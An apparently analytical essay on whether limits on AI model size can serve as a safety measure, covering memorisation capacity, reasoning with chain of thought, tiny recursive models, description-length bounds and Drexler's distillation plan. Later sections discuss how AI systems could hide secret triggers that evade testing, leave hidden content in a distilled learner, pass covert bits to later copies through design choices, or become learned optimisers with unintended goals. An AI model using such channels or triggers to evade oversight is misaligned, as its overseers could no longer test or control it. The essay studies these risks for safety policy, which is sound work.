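To measure how much a model stores, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore made up as many as 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. These details contain about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. The researchers turned them into short biographies, trained language models only on those biographies, and calculated how many bits each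 model must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, once they had met each fact 1,000 times. Other conditions changed the figure:

- With only 100 encounters per fact, it fell to about 1 bit.
- Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7.
- When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a label at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two.

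In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation using meaningless sequences. Each had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can only memorise them. The number of bits a model saves when it compresses a sequence shows how much of it the model has memorised.

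They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equal to about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add to what the models memorised.

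The result also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models that memorised random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

For a model with a billion parameters, these figures give:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 megabytes |
| Facts met 100 times in training | 1 | 125 megabytes |
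| Facts met 1,000 times in training | 2 | 250 megabytes |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 450 megabytes |
| Absolute maximum at 16 bits per parameter | 16 | 2 gigabytes |

Only the last row is a guaranteed limit, and it holds because a file can't contain more information than it has bits. The other rows record what particular training methods achieved. As Morris and colleagues point out, training may miss the best possible settings, so a better method could store more.

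About 40 million of the invented biographies would fit in 250 megabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, 20.5 billion words together, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that rate, a billion parameters could store the knowledge in about 3 billion words, or 29,000 books of 100,000 words each.

### Writing out the working

A transformer that answers immediately can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers, however hard the question is. If it writes out its working first, which researchers call *chain of thought*, it gets another full pass through the layers for every token it writes, and it can read its earlier results back from the text.

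Suppose a model has to determine whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer whose internal numbers have fixed precision can't do this in a single pass for strings of every length, whatever its parameters are. But the task is easy for a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each digit, because each new word depends only on the last word it wrote and the next digit.

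Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about this question. The results below are for an input of n tokens and a network whose internal numbers can grow in precision in proportion to the logarithm of n. For a million tokens, that precision is a small multiple of 20 bits.

| Tokens of working | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
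| None | Only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can |
| About log n | Still only that |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

The third row comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Nearly all theorists believe this row covers many more problems than the first two, but nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a related result for fixed precision. A transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can reproduce any circuit of T gates, although the network must widen slightly as the input grows.

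The proofs use the written text in place of a Turing machine's tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer:

1. adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current square;
2. looks back for the last time the machine was on that square;
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

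The transformer never changes its parameters or stores the tape inside itself. It needs only the text.

### One network for every program

The results in the table allow a different transformer for each problem. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger reason to doubt that a parameter cap limits what a model can compute. It constructs a single transformer of fixed size and proves that it can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

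The prompt is a program in a simple language. Its instructions move left or right on one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The transformer carries out these instructions and records each one as it goes, using an alphabet of only 23 tokens. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer about t log t tokens. The transformer is therefore another universal machine, and a parameter limit large enough to allow it does not rule out any computation in principle.

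The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that uses only the best match, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length of the computation. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) removes the last requirement. It proves that a fixed number of parameters with fixed precision is enough to imitate the machine if the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can use, is long enough to hold the machine's tape.

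*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to contradict this by proving that no single transformer of fixed precision can be universal for inputs of unlimited length. The two proofs probably differ in what can change as the input grows. In both positive results, either the precision or the context window has to grow, but the number of parameters does not. A cap on context length or on the number of tokens would therefore restrict these machines in a way that a cap on parameters does not.

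These theorems are about transformers with hand-chosen parameters. Training may never find such parameters, and a trained model makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

A developer under a parameter cap can still get more computation by letting the model run for longer. A model with a billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of working does as much arithmetic as a 10-trillion-parameter model would do for one token, if the larger model used all its parameters. The extra tokens don't give the smaller model any more stored knowledge.

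A network can also do its working without words, by feeding its internal numbers back into itself. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites earlier proofs that transformers with such a loop can do anything that written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds, as long as the process involves no randomness.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The best-known small network of this kind is the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy and AI systems have found hard. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts.

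TRM has two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a separate block of working numbers, and improves both in a loop:

1. It runs the network six times to update the working numbers, then once to update the answer.
2. It does this three times, which makes 21 runs.
3. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times, each time starting from where it stopped.

That is up to 336 runs of the same network, or 672 layers of computation from two layers of parameters.

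Training took about three days on four H100s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres. Jolicoeur-Martineau used 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. At test time TRM solves 1,000 variants and gives the most common answer. The paper, which won first prize in the *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) paper awards, compares its scores with those of general language models:

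| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok-4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

A slightly different version of TRM, with 5 million parameters, was trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and shuffled copies of them. It then solved 87.4 per cent of about 423,000 new puzzles, while DeepSeek R1 solved none. A larger version with four layers and half as many repetitions used about the same amount of computation but solved only 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised its few training examples instead of learning how to solve them.

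*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes an even smaller network, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters. It solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no training before it is given a puzzle.

### What the puzzle scores depend on

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public version of TRM that scored 40 per cent. Without the vote over 1,000 variants, it scored 29.25 per cent. It reached 38.25 per cent after the first round of its loop, so the later rounds added little. On these puzzles, repeated attempts helped much more than long chains of internal steps. Both add running time without adding parameters, so a parameter cap wouldn't prevent either.

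TRM gets a label with each puzzle, and Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that it solved nothing when they replaced the label with a blank or random one. The labels work because TRM's training set includes the example grids from the test puzzles, though not the answers. During training, TRM learns a separate list of 512 numbers for every variant of every puzzle. The researchers suggest that each list may act as a key to a small program for that puzzle, but they haven't confirmed this by looking inside the network.

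TRM's size depends on whether these lists are counted. With 960 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 training set and 1,000 variants of each, the lists could contain as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times the 7 million in the network. TRM would meet a cap of 10 million parameters if the cap counted only the network, but not if it counted every number learned in training. The Sudoku version has only one such list for all puzzles, so its result doesn't have this problem.

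Scores on public puzzles may also overstate a model's ability. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, withholds some puzzles. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM, TRM's predecessor, scored 41 per cent on public puzzles and 32 per cent on withheld ones. The two sets may not be equally hard, and ARC Prize considers the drop to be at the high end of normal variation. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a TRM that scored 10 per cent on the public part of ARC-AGI-2 and, after further training on the contest's own puzzles, 6.67 per cent on the withheld part.

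Later versions of TRM have done better without becoming much larger. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaces the nested loops with one loop and gains 5.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 with the same number of parameters in the network. It also cites work that raised TRM's Sudoku score to 98.75 per cent by running many slightly different attempts in parallel and choosing among them.

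*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 13.6 million parameters that scores 59.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The paper's experiments also show that such models can generalise poorly beyond their training range. One task was to fill in the plus, minus, times and divide signs in a calculation with a given result. TRM solved 98.8 per cent of these problems when the result was in the range it had trained on, but only 36.2 per cent when the result was higher. The paper's own model solved 71.2 per cent of the problems with higher results.

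### Small general models and the densing law

General language models have also become more capable at a given size. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training it on them. It solved 36.25 per cent, more than twice the score that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists for DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model with 25 times as many parameters. The two scores come from different test set-ups, and both models solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Li says a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but gives this as an illustration, not a measurement.

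*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, tries to measure the trend. It defines a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a model from a reference series would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number it has. A 5-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 10-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted a curve to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li gives the figure as 3.5 months, a nearly 11-fold increase every year.

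Li's example implies a much slower rate. A tenfold gain in three years is one doubling every 10.8 months. The table shows what each rate would mean for a cap of 10 billion parameters set at the end of 2023. The figures are the sizes of 2023 models that the best permitted model would match:

| End of | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 10.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
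| 2024 | 108 billion | 22 billion |
| 2025 | 1.2 trillion | 46 billion |
| 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 100 billion |

The lower entries in the fast column are an extrapolation, because the original study came out in 2024. They are also hard to check, since there were no open models of 12.5 trillion parameters in 2023. The slow column is based on a single example. But if the regulator wanted in 2023 to exclude anything as capable as a 70-billion-parameter model, the cap would have failed after about 10 months at the fast rate and 30 months at the slow one. To keep excluding such models for three years, the regulator would have had to lower the cap to 1 billion parameters at the slow rate, or to 8 million at the fast rate.

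A cap that applied to everyone might slow this trend, because developers often train small models on the output of much larger ones, which the cap would forbid.

### The case for counting parameters

The densing law compares models from different years. At any one time, larger models are usually more capable, and a regulator has to deal with the models that exist at the time. In the guided search tests, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved nearly four times as many logic problems as the 1-billion-parameter one. TRM's lead over large models was also brief. Grok-4 was already ahead of it when the paper came out. By the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, nearly five times TRM's score. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but Li very roughly estimates it at 900 billion parameters.

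The evidence that parameter count limits how many facts a model knows is even stronger. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, with answers that a model can't work out by reasoning. Many are about when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. At that rate, a model with 10 billion parameters would score about 32 points lower than one with a trillion.

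Better training methods and longer reasoning have done little to improve how well a model of a given size recalls facts. Li looked at 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, which could easily be chance, whereas the densing law predicts 1.29. Letting models reason before they answered added 2.3 points on average over 30 comparisons, and nothing on the most obscure questions. A cap on parameters set in 2023 would therefore limit a model's store of facts about as well in 2026.

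A cap meant to limit a model's knowledge should count all of its parameters, not only the active ones. In Li's results for models that use a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number explained 67 per cent of the variation in factual scores, while the active number explained only 41 per cent. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, models that used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters at a time could still store about three-quarters as much as ordinary models of the same total size. The active number is a better guide to how much arithmetic a model does per token.

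An inspector could use factual questions to estimate a model's size when its developer keeps that size secret. The estimate is rough and can be off by about a factor of three in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the method gives 4.7 trillion parameters, but the score is consistent with anything from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of a model that often refuses to answer.

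Benchmarks can make small models look better than they are. The Sudoku version of TRM solves 87.4 per cent of its puzzles, but the same design scored zero when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on mazes, which needed a different kind of layer. None of these networks can write a letter or answer a question about history, so their scores provide little evidence about whether small models can replace large ones in general.

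A safety limit has a different purpose, because a specialised system can be dangerous without being good at anything else. The smallest networks have succeeded on tasks such as Sudoku, mazes and coloured grids, where the question contains all the necessary information and has one correct answer. The densing law covers general models on standard benchmarks. Li's evidence for large models covers short factual questions that the model must answer from memory. None of these tests covers long practical jobs, such as breaking into a company's network, which require both knowledge and many steps.

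For such a job, a small model doesn't need to know everything a large one knows. It may be able to look up what it lacks, and its developer can fill its limited storage with a single subject. A billion parameters might hold 29,000 books' worth of knowledge, which is a tiny part of what people have written but would be a very large library on computer security.

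## What does a limit on size guarantee?

A limit on size guarantees a limit on stored information. A one-kilobyte program can't contain 10,000 random phone numbers, however long it runs. A small program that fits many examples will also probably make few mistakes on new examples of the same kind. In 2015 Drexler proposed using the limit on information as a safety measure, by shrinking a very capable AI system until it retained little except the ability to learn.

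### How many facts fit in a kilobyte

There are 2ⁿ strings of exactly n bits and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, including the empty string, so a limit of n bits allows fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs. A program that takes no input can produce only one output, so the programs of this kind within the limit can produce fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ different outputs in total.

*Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) used this count to show that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Among strings of any one length, fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter, and fewer than one in a million has one more than 20 bits shorter.

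If each phone number consists of ten random digits, it carries about 33.2 bits of information, and a list of 10,000 carries about 332,000 bits, or 41.5 kilobytes. There are 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible lists but fewer than 10²⁴⁰⁹ programs of up to one kilobyte, so the chance that any of those programs prints a randomly chosen list is less than one in 10⁹⁷'⁵⁹¹. A kilobyte has room for only about 240 of the numbers. If the order doesn't matter, a program can store the numbers from smallest to largest and save nearly 15 kilobytes, but the list still takes up 26.7 kilobytes.

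This guarantee covers only facts that a program can't work out from something shorter. The first 100,000 digits of pi, cut into groups of ten, look like a list of random phone numbers, but a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them. A short program with a network connection can also download the random phone numbers. And 42 one-kilobyte programs can together hold the whole list without any of them exceeding the limit.

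The guarantee also applies only to the total amount of information, so a size limit can keep out a large collection of facts but can't keep out any particular short one. Any one of the 10,000 numbers fits easily in a kilobyte, and so does a password or the address of a vulnerable server.

### What a short set of axioms can't prove

A counting argument shows that almost every list of 10,000 random numbers needs about 41.5 kilobytes, but not that any particular list does. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about how much space a particular list needs.

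Chaitin treats the axioms of a mathematical theory as a program. A computer that has the axioms can go through all possible proofs and print every theorem, so the axioms have a size in bits like any other program. The theorem is that there is a constant c, the same for all theories, with the following property. If a theory has n bits of axioms and never proves a false statement about description length, it can't prove that any particular string has a description length of more than

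**n + c**

The proof resembles a paradox about "the smallest number that can't be named in fewer than a hundred words", a phrase that names the number in thirteen. Imagine a program that contains the axioms and does the following:

1. It prints nothing at first, but goes through the theorems one by one.
2. It looks for a theorem that some string s has a description length greater than L, where L is more than the length of this program.
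3. If it finds one, it prints s and stops.

If the program ever stopped, it would be a description of s shorter than L, and the theorem it had found would be false. Since the theory proves no false statements of this kind, the program never finds such a theorem. The program's length is n + c because the axioms take up n and the instructions add a fixed amount c.

This would be a serious problem for a rule that limited description length instead of file size. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show that no program within the limit rebuilds the model. The 748-state machine that goes through every proof in ZF, the standard axioms for mathematics, takes up about 2.2 kilobytes. A machine that looked for theorems about description length would presumably need a few kilobytes too. If so, nobody could use those axioms to prove that a file breaks a 10-kilobyte limit on description length,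 even if the file is as large as DeepSeek-V3.

Chaitin's theorem restricts only proofs about description length, so a short set of axioms can still be very powerful. People often read more into the theorem, and Chaitin himself once wrote that he would like to be able to say that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. But ordinary arithmetic proves that n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, including numbers that take far more bits to describe than the axioms do. The cut-off also doesn't measure a theory's power. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that it depends on how one numbers the Turing machines, and that for any given theory some numbering makes it zero.

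A few well-chosen bits can settle many questions. Chaitin proves that roughly n bits of axioms are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt, because the only fact needed is how many of them do. For six-state Turing machines, that number fits in 58 bits. Anyone who knew it could run all the machines side by side until that many had halted, and would then know that the rest, including any still undecided, run forever. But this would take more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Chaitin also proves that such enormously long proofs are unavoidable unless the axioms already include nearly all the answers.

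### How size limits mistakes on new examples

Suppose a program correctly sorts a large set of example e-mails into spam and genuine messages. It might have found a real pattern, or it might have memorised the answers. A program much smaller than the list of answers has no room to memorise them all, which is a reason to expect it to do well on new e-mails.

The *Occam bound* makes this precise. It takes its name from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give it in a standard form. If a program of n bits is right on m examples drawn independently at random from one source, then with probability at least 1 − d its error rate on new examples from that source is at most

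**(n ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a one-kilobyte program, n is 8,000. With 100,000 examples and d = 0.01, the formula gives (5,545 + 4.6) / 100,000, or about 5.5 per cent. We can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the program gets no more than about one new e-mail in 18 wrong.

The proof is another count. A program with a true error rate of r gets one random example right with probability 1 − r, and all m right with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, which is at most e⁻ʳᵐ. For an error rate of 5.55 per cent and 100,000 examples, that is less than one chance in 10²⁴¹⁰. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs of 8,000 bits. Even if all of them were that bad, the chance that any one of them would get every example right is at most about one in 100. (For programs of different lengths, the same result holds in a language where no program is the beginning of another.)

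The number of examples has to grow in proportion to the program's length. A one-kilobyte program needs about 555,000 examples to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. With fewer than 5,550, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The same is true of large language models if we use their full size, because they have hundreds of times more parameters than documents in their training data, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

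*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by compressing the trained model and using the compressed length in the formula. Its version of the formula also allows mistakes on the training examples. The error rate on new examples can then exceed the rate on the training examples by at most √((n ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m), which is 16.7 percentage points for the one-kilobyte program. The guarantees are often better for larger models, because they depend on how far a model can be compressed after training. A cap on parameters could therefore make the guarantee worse.

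The same argument applies to AI agents that do machine learning research. They try many ideas on the same validation data, examples kept aside for comparing ideas, and could settle on one that works only on those examples. This effect is small, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes to how briefly the agents' results can be described. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any result an agent could have reached, and there are 50,000 validation examples, with 99 per cent probability the measured error rate is within 8.4 percentage points of the true one.

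However, short programs get this guarantee because there are few of them, not because they are simple. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) shows this with an extreme example. Suppose we number all possible rules for classifying data, shortest first, and consider only those whose number is m to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime up to 1,000. The rule for m = 7 takes about 289 kilobytes to write down, and the rule for m = 11 takes about 123 gigabytes, but there are only 168 candidates. If one of them classifies 1,000 random examples correctly, its error rate is almost certainly below 2 per cent, because the chance that any candidate with a higher error rate would do so is less than one in 3 million.

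A developer could therefore get the same guarantee without a size limit by publishing a list of 168 huge programs before seeing the data, then choosing one of them. A size limit is one convenient way to shorten the list of candidates.

### Unfamiliar inputs and rare disasters

The Occam bound applies only to new examples from the same source as the old ones. A spam filter that passed its tests in January has no guarantee in June if the spammers have changed their methods.

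Yang and colleagues show how the preference for short programs can make this problem worse. They compare two kinds of language model on tasks that break down into smaller ones, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where each step keeps only the last digit. The results of the steps are 4, 6 and 7. One kind of model sees all the working so far, while the other sees only the part it is currently solving and passes the answer back when it finishes.

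With enough examples, both kinds of model do well on problems like those in training. When the working is only slightly longer than in training, the model that sees everything fails, while the other stays accurate on much longer problems. The model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier result that happens to equal the final answer in every training example. Copying can take fewer bits to describe than the correct method, in which case a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the examples will pick the shortcut. Both rules have an excellent Occam bound, but only the correct method works on a new kind of problem.

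The bound also counts all errors equally, whether a mistake loses an advertisement or shuts down a power station. An error rate of 5.5 per cent allows 55,000 mistakes in a million uses. A disastrous mistake that happens once in a million uses has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing among 100,000 random examples. Lowering the bound on the error rate to one in a million for a one-kilobyte program would take about 5.5 billion examples.

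Someone can also hide a failure on purpose. A 128-bit secret code takes 16 bytes, and a program needs only a few more bytes to check for it. The program could work correctly until someone sends the code, and a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss the failure. Any size limit that leaves room for a useful program would also leave room for those extra bytes.

### Drexler's plan to separate learning from knowledge

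Drexler's 2015 proposal limits an AI system's size to remove knowledge from it, not to make it weak or accurate. The proposal assumes that AI systems can already design better AI systems and that nobody understands what they contain. People would use them anyway because they are so valuable, and no one has fully solved the danger of superintelligent agents, systems that pursue their own goals with far more than human ability.

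The plan also assumes that systems become good at improving AI before they become dangerous agents, or that developers can go back to an earlier, harmless version and try again. It then has several stages:

1. **Distillation.** An AI system rewrites an AI system, possibly itself, to be as short as possible. The result must still be able to learn a broad range of subjects and to improve AI systems, which the developers test by teaching it and then setting it tasks.
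2. **Knowledge metering.** The developers teach copies of this learner selected material and keep a record of what goes in. Each copy becomes a specialist in one subject, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft.
3. **Secondary distillation.** If a specialist no longer needs to learn, the developers can shrink it again to remove that ability, along with anything else its job doesn't require.
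4. **Checkpoint and restart.** A specialist begins each task from the same saved state, so that it doesn't accumulate information from one task to the next.

Drexler expects the first stage to remove vocabulary, because words take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later. A learner also can't deduce them, since logic doesn't determine whether people speak Chinese or English. History, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron would be removed for the same reason. Detailed plans for acting in the world should disappear too, because they need facts that learning in general doesn't require. Mathematics, logic and other formal subjects could remain.

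The short, distilled system would still be superintelligent. Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from *competence*, what a system can already do, and points out that we call infants intelligent although they lack adult skills. The system would be like an infant that could learn any subject faster and better than the best human expert. Limiting its size would limit what it knows at the start without limiting what it could learn to do.

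Ordinary machine learning already separates ability from facts to some extent. Karpathy's 200-line script contains no list of first names until it trains on one. Li also treats factual storage and "procedural capability" as two distinct resources. But this doesn't show that a system can keep its ability with hardly any facts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses a "cognitive core", a small language model that reasons well and looks up what it doesn't know. His main concern is that reasoning might itself require a lot of background knowledge.

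### How short the learner would be

Drexler gives no figure for the length of the distilled learner, but the strength of the guarantee depends on that length. A one-megabyte learner would hold much less knowledge than a language model, but it could still store the personal details of up to about 167,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, at 48 bits each.

The shortest possible learner might be useless. Universal search, for example, is very short but far too slow to be practical. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) therefore scores each learner on a weighted sum of its length and the resources it uses, with most of the weight on length. But each relevant bit of stored knowledge can halve the time a search takes, so a learner that has to be reasonably fast will keep some knowledge, and the weights determine how much.

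We also could not be sure that the learner had lost everything unnecessary. Distillation yields the shortest system that the AI doing the distilling could find, which may be longer than the shortest possible one, and the extra length could contain leftover facts or plans. By Chaitin's theorem, no one can prove that the learner is the shortest possible unless it is extremely short. Reading the learner may not help either, because Chaitin also shows that the shortest descriptions look like random noise.

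Drexler would rely on competition instead of inspection. If several systems compete to produce the shortest learner, a system that leaves a hidden plan in its learner should lose to one that doesn't. Drexler argues this works even if the systems would be untrustworthy in other jobs. The argument seems to hold for large amounts of leftover content. It is weaker for a few hundred bytes, which might be too little to decide the competition but enough for a secret trigger.

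### How the missing knowledge could return

The learner could get much of its lost knowledge back from a software library. Drexler thinks Turing machines are impractical for measuring length, and suggests a high-level language in which a program can call ready-made algorithms by number. The measured length then excludes the library's contents. A library of numerical methods would be fairly harmless, but one that included a trained language model would let the learner recover the vocabulary of dozens of languages with a call of a few bytes. The developers would have to check the library as carefully as the lessons.

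Inference is a harder problem because metering controls what the developers teach, but a learner can work out things nobody taught it. Drexler says the limits of inference are sometimes clear, as with vocabulary, but may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" with samples of everyday knowledge. Counting bits doesn't help, because a fact that follows from the lessons takes up no extra space. A system that knows enough chemistry to design medicines may be able to work out how to make poisons. The better the learner is at reasoning, the more it can get from the same lessons, and the plan calls for the best learner possible. Secondary distillation would reduce this risk, but only for specialists that don't need to learn on the job.

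The tasks also carry information. A request to design a hypersonic aircraft might reveal how thick the atmosphere is, what materials people can make and perhaps that they have enemies. If each task description is 10 kilobytes, a system that remembers everything will have 10 megabytes of descriptions after 1,000 tasks, while one that restarts for each task never has more than 10 kilobytes.

Drexler also considers a looser rule that would let systems keep useful products, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a shared catalogue. Storing each design in one standard form would leave less room for other information. But a system that can choose among 1,024 equally good designs can still record ten bits with each choice, and later copies could read them. A strict restart rule would close this channel, but every system would then have to rediscover what others had already found.

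Another drawback of restricting knowledge is that some jobs need a great deal of it. Drexler points out in the 2019 report that a translation system would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry. He argues that it could still be safe if its developers optimised it only for translating well and efficiently. On that view, a narrow task can provide some of the safety that the 2015 plan seeks from narrow knowledge.

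A combination of specialists might be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own. Most real jobs need several specialists. Drexler sketches an engineering system in which one handles communication with the customer, one turns the request into a specification, and others propose designs, test them in simulation and keep the catalogue. Together, they can contain far more knowledge than any one of them, just as 42 small programs can hold the whole list of phone numbers. Drexler accepts that the techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the plan, called the range of safe uses an open question.

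A limit on the combined size of the specialists would cap how much the whole system can store, but not what it can do with what it stores. Drexler notes that designing a circuit and planning a strategy are both ways of finding means to an end, with no sharp boundary between them. A set of specialists that can propose, test and improve circuits already has most of the structure needed to do the same with plans.

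## What do optimisers build when only small solutions are allowed?

An *optimiser* is a process, such as training or evolution, that searches among candidates for those that score well. If every candidate has to be small, none can store a long list of answers, so the one that scores best usually has to work out its answers when it runs. Searching is one compact way to do that, and a program that searches needs a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. The case for worrying about this is mostly theoretical, although experiments have tested one part of it, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple rules.

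### Noughts and crosses in 152 bytes

A game of noughts and crosses can reach 5,478 different positions. Four bits are enough to name one of the nine squares, so a table with a reply for every position takes 21,912 bits, or about 2.7 kilobytes. This Python function plays perfectly without a table and is 152 bytes long:

```
def f(a,b):
 if any(b&w==w for w in(7,56,448,73,146,292,273,84)):return-1,0
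 return max([(-f(b,a|1<<i)[0],i)for i in range(9)if not(a|b)>>i&1]or[(0,0)])
```

`a` stands for the squares held by the player to move, and `b` for the opponent's squares. The eight numbers in the second line of code represent the eight winning lines. If the opponent has just completed one, the function returns −1, for a loss. A full board with no winner counts as 0, for a draw. Otherwise the function tries every free square, calls itself to see how well the opponent could do from there, and picks the square that leaves the opponent worst off.

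The function takes less space than the table but more time. To choose the first move of a game, it examines 549,946 positions, many of them repeatedly, while the table needs a single look-up. Someone could shrink the table by treating rotated and reflected boards as the same, which leaves 765 positions and 383 bytes, plus the code for rotating and reflecting the board. A limit of 200 bytes would exclude both tables and allow the function. In chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, no computer could hold the full table, and the 4,096-byte chess programs also use search.

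Some short methods don't use search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that noughts and crosses can be played perfectly with simple rules, such as completing a line when possible and otherwise blocking the opponent's. An optimiser that can't fit the table within the size limit might therefore build rules like these instead of search.

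If search replaces the table, the goal takes up very little of the program. Replacing the minus sign in `return-1` with a space gives a program that plays just as skilfully to lose. To make the table lose on purpose, someone would have to recalculate thousands of entries.

### Search as a compressed policy

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation. The table is a policy written out in full, and the function is a policy in compressed form. Hubinger and colleagues apply this idea to AI training, and call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition the function is an optimiser and the table isn't, even if the two always play the same moves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser either, because its designer did the search for a good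 shape.

A network that training produces and that searches in this way is a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions makes learned optimisers more likely. They give the example of a program that has to output the way through one particular maze. If the route has 10,000 turns, each left or right with no pattern, a list of them takes 1,250 bytes. A general program for finding a path through any maze takes a few hundred bytes, however long the route is. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

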